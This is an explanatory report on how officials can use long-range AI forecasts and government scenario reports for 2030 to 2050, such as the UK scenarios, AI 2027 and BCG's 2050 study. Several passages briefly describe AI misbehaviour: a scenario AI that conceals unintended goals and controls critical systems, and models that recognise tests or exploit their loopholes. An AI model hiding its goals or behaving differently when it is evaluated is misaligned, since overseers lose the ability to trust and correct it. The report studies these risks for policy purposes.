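# Acting on long-range AI forecasts: scenario reports for the 2030s to 2050s and how governments and the public respond

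## What long-range AI forecasts are and why they are hard to act on

Long-range AI forecasts are claims about what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do years or decades from now, and how this will affect work, security and public life. Governments, international organisations, research institutes and AI companies publish them, often as reports covering the years to 2030, 2040 or 2050. Many of these reports describe possible futures in detail but give much less detail about which measure a government should adopt, in what year and at what cost.

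Suppose an official in a labour ministry receives a report saying that AI may match human experts by 2030, by 2050, or never. The minister wants advice by Friday on whether the government should pay for a large retraining programme and whether the decision can wait for the next budget. If 2030 is right, a programme that needs five years to reach workers is already late. If 2050 is right, the same programme would prepare people to work with machines that nobody has yet designed. If AI never matches human experts, much of the money would have been better spent elsewhere. The report gives the official no good grounds for picking a date.

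### What the terms mean

Long-range forecasts concern the arrival of transformative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Transformative AI* means AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. One example would be AI that did most scientific research and so multiplied the rate of economic growth. *AGI* is defined by ability rather than consequences. It means AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level, such as a system that could stand in for a competent accountant, translator, site manager and most other workers. Writers use the term loosely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses it for a level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks, which may not be the same as most economically valuable work.

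Whether a definition of AGI includes physical work can move a forecast by years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) includes four possible futures drawn up by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In the one with the fastest progress, AI systems in 2030 match or surpass people in cognitive work but still lag behind them in most physical tasks. A forecaster who counts only desk work would say that AGI had arrived in that year, while one who also counts nursing and plumbing would say that it had not.

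A *timeline* is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. Ideally it is a probability distribution, such as (with illustrative numbers) a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 75% by 2100. This shows an official both the chance of an early arrival and the chance of none this century, while "AGI by 2045" gives neither. More generally, a *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a date that someone can later check. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and practised forecasters. Its median forecast is that training and running AI will take 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030, which a statistician will be able to check in 2031.

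A *scenario* is a coherent story of one possible future. Planners use scenarios to test their plans, usually without assigning them probabilities. In the OECD's "progress slows" scenario, for example, AI systems in 2030 are useful assistants with deep knowledge but still cannot robustly learn new skills. The official can ask how her retraining programme would fare in that world without believing it is likely.

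A *recommended scenario*, finally, describes what its authors think should happen. The OECD's *AI's potential futures* comes close to this when it presents ten benefits, including faster drug discovery and better jobs, as a vision of AI as a force for good, and lists ten policy actions to achieve it. Readers who mistake such a vision for a prediction will conclude that the benefits will come without any action, while reading a scenario as a forecast will lead them to prepare for one future and neglect the rest. Both mistakes are easy to make because a sentence like "by 2040, AI will do most routine casework" could open any of these texts.

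### Known odds and deep uncertainty

Officials who deal with house fires usually work with *risk* in the narrow sense, meaning they can list the possible outcomes and estimate the odds from long records. They can then calculate whether a preventive measure is worth buying. If a measure costs C and would prevent a loss L that has probability p, it pays for itself on average when p is greater than C/L. For example, a hypothetical measure that costs 100 million and would prevent a loss of 1 billion is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 10%.

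An official can apply the same formula to AI but doesn't know p. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers asked for the probability that AI progress would speed up enough to fit six years of advances, like those from 2018 to 2024, into two. The median answer was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction. If the loss in the example depended on that event, the measure would be justified at 20% but not at 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% for a world in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, and that would be high enough to justify the measure.

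*Deep uncertainty* is a situation in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. The loss L is then as uncertain as the probability p. Some economists expect new jobs to offset the ones that AI removes, while others expect a significant fall in employment and wages, so a ministry that has to estimate the loss must first decide whom to believe. Writing down a best guess has some merit, because a decision-maker always acts on some probability, whether she states it or not. But a best guess of 14%, halfway between 8% and 20%, has no record of past cases to support it, and it hides a disagreement that the minister ought to hear about.

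These problems get worse the further ahead a forecast looks, because small disagreements compound. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less computing power developers need for the same performance. According to Bengio and colleagues, studies suggest that it improves about threefold a year, but rates from twofold to sixfold remain possible. Over four years, the low rate gives a 16-fold gain and the high rate a gain of nearly 1,300-fold. In a forecast for 2050, errors can compound for two more decades, and the forecaster must also guess when such rates will stop.

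### Collingridge's dilemma

The difficulty of foreseeing a technology's effects in time to control them predates AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge argued that nobody can predict the social consequences of a technology early in its life, and that by the time people discover the bad ones, the economy has grown around the technology and control is extremely difficult. He called this the "dilemma of control" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, 2018) and wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). His example was the car. In 1908 a government could have changed its design and use without much trouble, but had no way to anticipate the air pollution.

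*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why a technology's effects become known late. They become evident only as people build the technology into products, use it, scale it up and make it part of social and economic life. These same steps make the technology harder to change, so governments have less room to act by the time they understand its effects.

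Societies have brought technologies under control before, so the Collingridge dilemma cannot hold in its strictest form. Collingridge himself described late change as expensive, difficult and slow, not as impossible. Most technologies also spend years between infancy and entrenchment, when some effects are visible and some choices are still open, and officials need to know how long that period lasts.

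There are reasons to think the time available to shape AI is short. Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, and that at least 700 million people use leading systems every week. Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download, after releasing it, so a regulator who finds a fault in such a model cannot order a recall. But adoption is uneven. In much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, probably fewer than one person in ten uses AI, and a medical system that reaches human-level accuracy in research often needs three to five more years before hospitals use it widely. A health ministry may therefore still have time to shape AI in its field when an education ministry no longer does.

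### The evidence dilemma

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England started the International AI Safety Reports to give policymakers a shared scientific account of the technology. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the reports. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026 (Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report contains no specific policy recommendations.

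Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice governments face when AI capabilities change quickly but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may adopt measures that do not work or that do harm, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Collingridge worried that governments would have to act early without knowing a technology's effects, but at that stage the technology was at least still easy to change. In the evidence dilemma, early measures can also become entrenched, and a bad rule may be about as hard to remove as a harmful technology.

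Warning labels on AI-generated video, an obvious thing to require, show how that might happen. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, labels raised viewers' accuracy in identifying such videos from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most people still missed the fakes. A parliament that passed a labelling law and did nothing more would have left most of the problem in place.

Collecting evidence faster would help, but it is difficult for several reasons. Results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. Models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and to exploit loopholes in the test. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold what they know, and victims of AI-enabled fraud often stay silent out of embarrassment. Some abilities have also appeared abruptly. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers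 once users prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. If they are common, a government cannot rely on seeing warning signs build up gradually before it acts.

Bengio and colleagues think that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or stop, for example for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate sharply if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Given this uncertainty, policies that assume rapid adoption may come too early, and policies that assume slow adoption may prove too weak. Bengio and colleagues therefore regard contingency planning across several scenarios as essential.

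### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

The evidence in that edition stops at December 2025, and researchers have since begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining the work of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express reports. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. *Research acceleration* (2026), published by Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, gives internal figures for the company's agents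 (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). They succeeded in an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers unsolved since 1859, after working on it with Claude for about six weeks. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that two organisations specialising in computer-checked proofs reviewed the code and said they were confident that it was correct. Formal recognition takes at least two years under the prize rules, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

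The figure for Anthropic is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that METR thinks the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Better tests may not settle the matter soon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's next survey of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that such abilities are becoming harder to measure.

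Even so, the numbers should change how the official reads her report. Superforecasters gave an 8% chance, and AI experts 20%, to a threefold acceleration, meaning six years of progress in two. One company now shows roughly a twofold acceleration on one index. That does not establish a threefold acceleration across the industry, but it makes it hard to keep treating one as a possibility only for the distant future. The politics have also changed. After several hacking incidents involving AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown in the development of the most advanced models. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among the supporters, and Donald Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia among the opponents. A minister may have to take a position on the slowdown within months, whatever the ministry believes about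 2050.

The report will also be somewhat out of date by the time the official reads it. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain that the safety report's leaders found a yearly edition too slow and issued an interim update to the first one.

### From a report to a decision

The official can still give useful advice without knowing the date. The work has to be done in order, because most steps depend on the result of the one before.

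1. Identify the report. She establishes whether it contains forecasts, scenarios or recommendations, and what level of AI its dates refer to.
2. Check it. She looks at who wrote it, where its evidence stops, and how earlier forecasts of the same kind turned out.
3. Decide on timing. She compares how long a measure takes to work with how much warning the government is likely to get.
4. Choose measures. She looks for those that would be worth having in several futures, including one in which progress stalls.
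5. Set triggers. A trigger is an observable event or measurement, named in advance, that starts a measure or a review.
6. Reckon with other people. The public may not respond to a forecast as its authors hope. Households and firms may turn to self-protection, lowering their own exposure to a risk without waiting for a public measure. And her own government may prefer reactive policy, which answers a harm only after it has occurred.

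## Government scenario reports for 2030: how they are built and what they say

The official in the labour ministry first has to work out what kind of report she has. If she works in London, it may well be *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published on 15 June by the Government Office for Science, which advises UK ministers on science. The Office hopes that all departments will use the report's five stories about AI in 2030 as a shared baseline for planning. They are scenarios in the strict sense, so the Office neither predicts nor recommends any of them. To know what she can do with them, the official needs to know how the Office chose these five.

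### From 32 combinations to five

The method goes back to 2023, when the Government Office for Science quickly wrote a first set of scenarios for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. That set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), is dated January 2024, but the Office published it in April 2025. More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government contributed, and the Office also asked 32 members of the public for their views on the scenarios.

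The team began with 27 questions about AI that were important and hard to answer, such as whether AI systems would improve themselves and whether countries would bring chip production home. It grouped them into five *critical uncertainties*: what AI can do, who owns and has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

For each of the five uncertainties, the team described two outcomes for 2030, both extreme but still plausible. For capability, the low outcome is AI that responds only when someone calls on it and has a human overseeing it. The high outcome is an early form of AGI that can act without human input and improve itself. The team conceded that such pairs were unrealistically simple, but they kept the number of possible combinations to 32 (2⁵).

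Thirty-two futures are too many to plan for, so the team used *morphological analysis* to narrow them down. It checked every outcome against every other and discarded combinations that seemed particularly implausible, which left 13. Experts thought, for example, that close international cooperation fitted well with safe AI, and that highly capable AI fitted well with poor cooperation because it could set off an arms race. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 40 pairs to check. Ruling out one pair removes eight of the 32 combinations, since the other three uncertainties can still go either way, so a few judgements about what is plausible can eliminate most of the futures.

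Experts then voted for the five scenarios they found most diverse and informative, and the team wrote these up as full narratives. A scenario's place among the five is not a sign that it is probable, because the vote could exclude a likely future that resembled another on the list or include an unlikely one that would broaden readers' thinking.

She also should not assume that a future is improbable because the scenarios leave it out. None of the 2026 scenarios combines highly capable AI with low adoption, although the Government Office for Science acknowledges that this could happen. Law, workplace habits or restricted access might keep firms from using very capable systems. Fewer people would then lose their jobs, and a retraining programme designed for mass displacement would be largely wasted.

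### What the 2026 update changed

For the update, the Office worked with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. They kept the method and most of the uncertainties. The main change, made after comments from reviewers, was to add *labour displacement* as a sixth uncertainty. In 2023 the effect on jobs was part of the uncertainty about use, which made it easy to confuse the spread of AI with the loss of jobs. The team also moved shortages of computing power and data from the ownership heading to capability, and rewrote the evidence for all six uncertainties.

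Six uncertainties with two outcomes each would give 64 combinations. However, the Office describes the elimination and the vote only for the original 2023 scenarios, and most of the 2026 scenarios are reworked versions of those.

The team now scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The scores are relative to what could plausibly happen by 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI that is substantially more capable than today's, and a 1 for adoption means widespread use. The scores are also matters of judgement. The Slow Burn scenario, for example, gets a 3 for access to AI in its narrative but a 2 in the annex that compares it with its predecessor.

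The team also relaxed its original principle of leaving out any largely benign future. It had excluded such futures in 2023 because most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would need government action. The new set includes one fairly hopeful scenario, which the Office added to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

### Three capability paths and five scenarios

The five scenarios follow three paths for what AI can do. On the slowest, AI in 2030 outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. It writes nearly all computer code and can finish jobs that would take an experienced person days, if the result is easy to check. It remains weak at original ideas, open-ended work and retaining what it learns on the job. On the middle path, recent progress continues. AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks, can do most of what a remote worker does,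 and completes projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. On the fastest path, AI outperforms human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks because automated AI research leads to rapid self-improvement.

Two scenarios follow the slowest path. In *Slow Burn*, firms use AI widely but give it little autonomy. The economy gains little, and job losses are mostly limited to the most junior roles. In *Open Frontier*, AI is no more capable, but open-weight models have closed most of the gap with the best closed ones. Businesses adapt these cheap models to their own needs, and productivity rises considerably. Criminals and hostile states also use them for cyberattacks that run for weeks. Firms in technology, finance and professional services lay off junior staff and some middle managers.

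The middle path also has two scenarios. In *Augmented Growth*, about half of businesses have adopted AI, and most use it to increase output rather than to make deep job cuts. Unemployment stays stable, and real wages grow at a rate last seen in the 2000s. In *Transformation Economy*, two US companies dominate the market. From 2029, most firms automate many of the jobs that can be done remotely, and unemployment rises to recession levels. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Much of the profit goes abroad, tax revenue falls, and growth is lower than it would otherwise have been.

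*Take-Off* is the only scenario on the fastest path. The economy grows as it did in the post-war boom while unemployment rises above recession levels. The United States and China are in an arms race and neglect safety. During training, the leading system acquired goals that its developers did not intend. It conceals these goals and controls critical systems.

For a labour ministry, the most useful comparison is between the two middle scenarios. Both score 3 for capability, but labour displacement scores 2 in Augmented Growth and 4 in Transformation Economy. The ministry could therefore forecast AI capability perfectly and still be uncertain about employment. It would also need to know how much firms let AI do unsupervised, and whether they use it to expand or to cut staff.

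The two scenarios also differ in what workers would need to learn. In Augmented Growth, people direct teams of AI agents, and many of the new jobs involve integrating and overseeing AI. In Transformation Economy, new jobs depend on manual skill, physical presence and human contact. A course on supervising AI agents would prepare people well for the first scenario but help few of them in the second.

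An annex lists the conditions for the scenarios with high adoption and displacement. AI must become much cheaper than an employee doing the same job, the world's AI computing power must keep growing exponentially, and the UK must keep its access to foreign models. The official may find these conditions more useful than the stories, because her analysts can check each one.

### How the 2023 scenarios have aged

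Much of what the 2023 report placed at the far end of the plausible range is now unremarkable. For example, a length of task that was extreme in 2023 is close to the minimum in the 2026 report. In the most advanced 2023 scenario, *Advanced AI on a Knife Edge*, a company releases a system that it calls AGI, which is powerful partly because it can work on the same task "for several days or weeks". In the 2026 report, even on the slowest path, AI can do work that would take an experienced person days. The comparison is inexact because the first description refers to how long the AI works and the second to how long a person would need. The 2023 system could also handle almost any task, not just those with results that are easy to check.

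In the same 2023 scenario, testers cannot tell whether the AI behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues described the beginnings of this problem in real models in February 2026. In another scenario, *AI "Wild West"*, authoritarian states release some of the most advanced models by 2030. According to the 2026 report, China has led in open-weight models since the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a cheaply trained system in January 2025.

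The most pessimistic scenario about AI progress has also become more optimistic. In the 2023 version, *AI Disappoints*, AI in 2030 still struggles with multi-step tasks and usually needs close supervision. By 2026, the Office judged that AI systems already operated with high autonomy. *Slow Burn*, which replaced *AI Disappoints*, is based on the view that AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities take longer to arrive.

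Expectations for robots have moved the other way. In *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, the 2023 scenario about job losses, a breakthrough in robotics and self-driving vehicles puts taxi and freight drivers among the hardest hit, along with workers in IT and accounting. The 2026 team expects automation of physical work to lag behind automation of office work. An official who used the 2023 scenarios to plan retraining might have started with drivers, but using the 2026 set she would start with junior office staff.

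Readers who compare scores between the two editions can also get the direction of change wrong. When the team turned AI "Wild West" into Open Frontier, it lowered the capability score from 3 to 1 to show that progress slows in this scenario. But the AI in the new version is more capable than the AI in the old one, because the whole scale has moved up.

The 2026 set will become outdated too, and some of its evidence was already old when it appeared. The annex on capability includes an estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. The introduction gives newer figures from METR, in which the length of software tasks that models complete about half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. At one doubling every seven months, it would have reached only about 40 minutes. METR's later assessment of Anthropic is relevant to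 the difference between the middle and fastest paths, which depends largely on whether automated AI research brings diminishing returns or keeps speeding itself up. Anyone using the scenarios in late 2026 should take such findings into account.

### Why the scenarios leave out UK policy

Both sets of scenarios leave out any new action by the UK government so that officials can use them to test policies. Officials could not test a proposed AI law in a future that already contained one, because they would count its benefits twice or find that it made no difference. With new UK policy left out, they can ask what a retraining programme, for example, would add.

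The drawback of assuming no government action is that each scenario describes a future that will almost certainly not happen. The Government Office for Science wrote of the first set that it is implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. The recession-level unemployment in Transformation Economy might follow if ministers did not respond, so a minister who quoted it as the expected outcome would be misusing the report. The assumption also makes the scenarios bleaker than the futures the country is likely to face, although ministers can make things worse as well as better.

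The rule is hard to follow. In Augmented Growth, the Five Eyes countries agree on shared safety standards for the most capable AI. The UK belongs to this intelligence alliance, so its government must have helped to negotiate the standards. Public services also improve greatly in that scenario, which is hard to imagine without decisions by ministers. Augmented Growth is therefore hopeful partly because of policy, and an official who used it to test an international agreement on AI safety would find that the scenario already includes much of what the agreement is meant to achieve.

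### Why they carry no probabilities

The Office also declined to estimate how likely each scenario is. Under deep uncertainty a single figure would mean little, and departments might plan only for the scenario rated most likely. The five scenarios also cannot be given probabilities that add up to 100%, because the Office expects the real future to combine elements of several scenarios or to pass from one into another.

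Without probabilities, however, the official cannot weigh the cost of a measure against the chance of the loss it would prevent. If that loss occurs only in Transformation Economy and Take-Off, she needs to know how likely a world like either of those is, and the report gives no estimate.

She may then supply a probability without noticing. If she treats the five scenarios as equally likely, the two with very high unemployment have a combined chance of 40%. If she instead treats the three capability paths as equally likely and splits the middle path evenly between its scenarios, the combined chance is 50%. Both figures depend only on how many scenarios the team chose to write.

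The Office does make some judgements of likelihood. One of its key findings is that the market for the most advanced AI is "expected to remain highly concentrated" towards 2030. In the Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at that level, so the Office apparently considers this scenario less likely than some of the others. It also argues that more data cannot resolve uncertainty of this kind. This claim seems too strong, because the Office advises departments to measure which future is approaching. A rough range with reasons, such as "unlikely, but above one in ten", would have been more useful to the official than no estimate, without implying much precision.

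### Other scenarios for 2030

Other organisations have built different sets of scenarios for the same period. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) varies only the pace of AI progress, which stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each. They differ in the speed of progress and in how concentrated control of the most advanced AI is. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) combines progress in AI with the development of workers' skills. Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre, published four scenarios in February 2026.

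| Maker | Scenarios | Axes | Use of probabilities | Intended user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2023 set | 5 | Capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; use; geopolitics | None; experts found the scenarios plausible | UK policymakers, industry and civil society |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 set | 5 | Capability; distribution and access; security; adoption; labour displacement; global cooperation | None; outside the report's scope | All UK government departments |
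| OECD | 4, with variations | Pace of AI progress | Treats all four as plausible | Policymakers and analysts who need a baseline |
| Centre for Future Generations | 5, with two endings each | Speed of progress; concentration of development | Presents them as possible futures | Decision-makers, with attention to Europe |
| World Economic Forum | 4 | AI advancement; talent development | Presents them as potential trajectories | Companies planning strategy and investment |

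The choice of axes determines which questions a set of scenarios can help answer. The OECD scenarios differ only in the pace of progress, so they do not separate a future like Augmented Growth from one like Transformation Economy, which a labour ministry needs to tell apart. They are better suited to an agency that tests AI systems or plans computing capacity. The Centre for Future Generations says its two dimensions are not precisely defined and the position of each scenario is approximate. Its scenarios are likely to be most useful to someone deciding how much to depend on a few foreign suppliers.

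The World Economic Forum's scenarios take workforce skills as given, which limits their use to the labour ministry, even though they seem a natural choice. In the most favourable one, *Supercharged Progress*, AI advances very fast and enough people have the skills to benefit. A single company can reasonably treat the skills of a whole workforce as an outside condition because it has little influence over them. A ministry considering a retraining programme wants to change those skills, so testing the programme in Supercharged Progress would assume the success that the test is meant to establish. The ministry could still compare the scenarios to see how much difference skills might make.

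The sets also differ on the slowest plausible future. The OECD's plausible range includes a plateau at about the current level of AI, according to the Indian newspaper The Northlines. The UK set has no such scenario, since even its lowest capability score means substantial progress. Models have improved since the OECD paper appeared in February 2026, so a plateau at that month's level is no longer possible. Progress could still stall later, and an official who relies only on the UK set will not learn how her programme would fare if it did.

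Agreement between the scenario sets is weaker confirmation than it appears, because they draw on some of the same people and evidence. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's first author, is on the UK report's list of outside experts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* used the OECD scenarios, and the UK team used that report as a source.

### How governments have used the reports

Most of the published evidence on how these reports are used comes from the organisations that produced them. The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios to test policies and that the scenarios are in regular demand, but it does not name a policy that changed as a result. Thirteen departments and agencies, including the Treasury and the Home Office, sent people to the workshops for the 2026 set. This shows interest in the scenarios, but not that departments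 will act on them.

The Department of Health and Social Care supplied the most detailed example, in a case study its own staff wrote for the 2026 report. They extended three of the five scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, further into the future. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, researchers and others about the risks and opportunities for health and care, and used the answers to refine the scenarios. The case study reports no decision that came out of this work.

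The department's choice of scenarios is also open to question. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and so dropped both scenarios in which progress slows, although the Office advises users to test a policy against all five. The department's staff argued that the important question for health care was how the health system would use advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. That approach is reasonable for finding out where hospitals would come under strain, but it does not guard against spending heavily on systems that turn out less capable than expected.

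Some uses of the scenarios are publicly documented. A version of the first UK set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, is an annex to the government's discussion paper on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). According to the OECD's page for *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, the paper contributed to the international safety report, where Bengio and colleagues do present its four scenarios. Both examples show that one document contributed to another, but not that a government changed its spending or rules.

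Independent evidence that departments use the scenarios would have to come from someone with no stake in them, such as an auditor who traced a change in a department's budget to a stress test. Press reports may not provide it. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a trade press article, repeats the Office's account of how departments could use the new set but gives no example of a department that has done so. When the official tells her minister that other departments rely on these scenarios, she should add that the claim comes from the office that wrote them.

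## Reports that look to 2040 and 2050, and how the media relay them

The UK scenarios stop at 2030, but a retraining programme that takes five years to reach workers would only start to help them after that, so the labour ministry official also needs reports that look further ahead. Research groups, consultants and economists produce these reports, which differ in kind more than the government scenarios do. Some are forecasts, some are scenarios, and one is a recommendation. A minister who reads about them in a newspaper may find it hard to tell which is which.

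### AI 2027, a forecast told as a story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicts that superhuman AI will change the world over the next decade more than the Industrial Revolution did, and it tells a detailed story of how that might happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, the first author, is a former OpenAI researcher. Some of the story is openly invented, including OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads its rivals by three to nine months. But the authors wrote that they aimed for predictive accuracy and were not making recommendations, so officials should treat the story as a forecast.

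The authors wrote in chronological order, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out decisions under pressure, and on comments from more than 100 people.

Writing a scenario in sequence makes authors explain how each stage leads to the next, which a forecaster who only names a date can avoid. It also produces claims that others can check. In the story's mid-2025, for example, AI agents can order a burrito or add up a month's spending, but they are unreliable and few people use them, while specialised agents are already changing how programmers work.

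But a long story is much less likely to come true than any one of its parts. For example, if ten developments must happen in sequence and each has an 80% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that they depict only one of many possible futures. The official can use a single claim from the story, such as the one about programmers, without believing the rest.

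The story has two endings, called "race" and "slowdown". The authors say they wrote the first without aiming for a particular outcome. They added the second, which starts from roughly the same premises, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. It would therefore be a mistake to read the two endings as equally likely.

The title has caused a different misunderstanding. On 22 November 2025 the authors added a note saying that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive. When they published the story, 2027 was their *modal* year, the single most likely one, but their medians were somewhat later. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, the years before it 10% in total, and the decades after it the remaining 70%. Her most likely year is 2027, even though she thinks AGI will probably arrive later.

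### AI 2040, a plan told as a story

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published a second story, *AI 2040: Plan A* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). This time the group recommends a scenario rather than forecasting one, though it considers the scenario plausible enough to aim for. In the story, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the US and Chinese governments take decisive action.

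The plan begins with a US presidential campaign in which both candidates face constant questions about AI and try out increasingly dramatic ideas. Governments around the world then negotiate severe limits on AI progress and robot production. Even with these limits, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote that a reader quoted in the comments under the announcement. That is roughly 70% a year. A "Citizen's Dividend" shares out the gains, so the average person's real wealth also rises about 200-fold.

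Another reader, Csaba Tóth, admired the detail but thought the plan relied on unstated political assumptions. It seems to assume that by 2028 political leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence that is inseparable from relations with China. He argued that most politicians treat AI and China as unrelated subjects and find the idea of superintelligence absurd.

Tóth also asked why the US government never takes over the AI companies in the story. It has legal powers and precedents for doing so, many voters dislike the companies, and a candidate could easily promise a takeover. He doubted that the government would leave superintelligence under private control if it believed the technology was dangerous enough to justify a deal with China.

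Tóth's first objection weakens the claim that Plan A is plausible enough to aim for. It does not refute the plan as a recommendation, because a plan can be right even if governments are unlikely to adopt it. The objection also matters to the official, because her ministry cannot decide for Washington or Beijing. If she took 2040 from the title as the expected date, she would be assuming that both governments will follow the plan.

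### Four business scenarios and one research programme for 2050

*Beyond Tomorrow* (Lang, Iny and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), is the most widely reported study of 2050 discussed here. It is written mainly for chief executives and describes four scenarios, which Lang and colleagues say are not forecasts. They analysed a hundred long-term trends and interviewed dozens of experts. For the dimensions they considered most important, such as technology, trade and energy, they identified a range of plausible developments and combined these into four consistent and contrasting worlds. They then estimated how 20 measures, from economic growth to happiness, might look in each.

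| Scenario | World economic growth per year | What brings it about | Other features in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Abundance | 5.0% | A treaty on AI after years of cyberattacks | People work about 25% fewer hours |
| Digital Darwinism | 4.0% | Fast technical progress with little regulation | The richest 1% hold nearly half of all wealth |
| Climate Coalition | 2.5% | Extreme weather in the late 2020s | Fossil fuels supply 35% of energy, down from 81% |
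| Battling Blocs | 1.8% | Rivalry between closed economic blocs | Trade falls from 57% to 35% of world GDP |

AI has the largest effect in the AI Abundance scenario. Governments at first decline to regulate AI. From 2032 a series of cyberattacks, probably by states, disables hospitals and power grids and affects more than a billion people. In 2035 governments sign a treaty that opens every model with more than 10 trillion parameters to auditors and creates a global regulator. General-purpose robots arrive in 2041, and in 2045 the OECD countries agree to pay citizens an income whether or not they have a job. Most of the remaining work is in care, overseeing AI, and manual trades such as plumbing.

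The good outcome in AI Abundance thus depends on a treaty that governments sign only after a disaster. An official could not use this scenario to test whether such a treaty is needed, for the same reason she could not use the UK's Augmented Growth to test an AI safety agreement.

BCG's scenarios stay close to historical growth rates. Over 25-year periods since 1850, world growth has been between 1.0% and 4.8% a year, and even AI Abundance goes only slightly beyond that record. BCG's *Beyond Tomorrow* web page says that an AI future dramatically different from the present is possible but "not the most likely trajectory". That may be right, but scenarios chosen to stay close to historical experience are not evidence for it. Plan A's growth rate of 70% a year is far outside BCG's range. An official who used only BCG's scenarios would conclude that her programme works in every future without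 having tested it in the kind that the AI Futures Project expects.

AI2050, a programme of the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, works backwards from an imagined 2050 in which AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial to society, and asks "What happened?" Planners call this approach *backcasting*. The programme funds research on the problems that would have to be solved to reach that future, and in November 2025 it announced $18 million in awards. Its subjects include drug discovery suited to the genetic diversity of African populations. Backcasting can help the official identify which problems need work, but it can't help her estimate the odds of success, because it assumes success.

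### What economists expect by 2050

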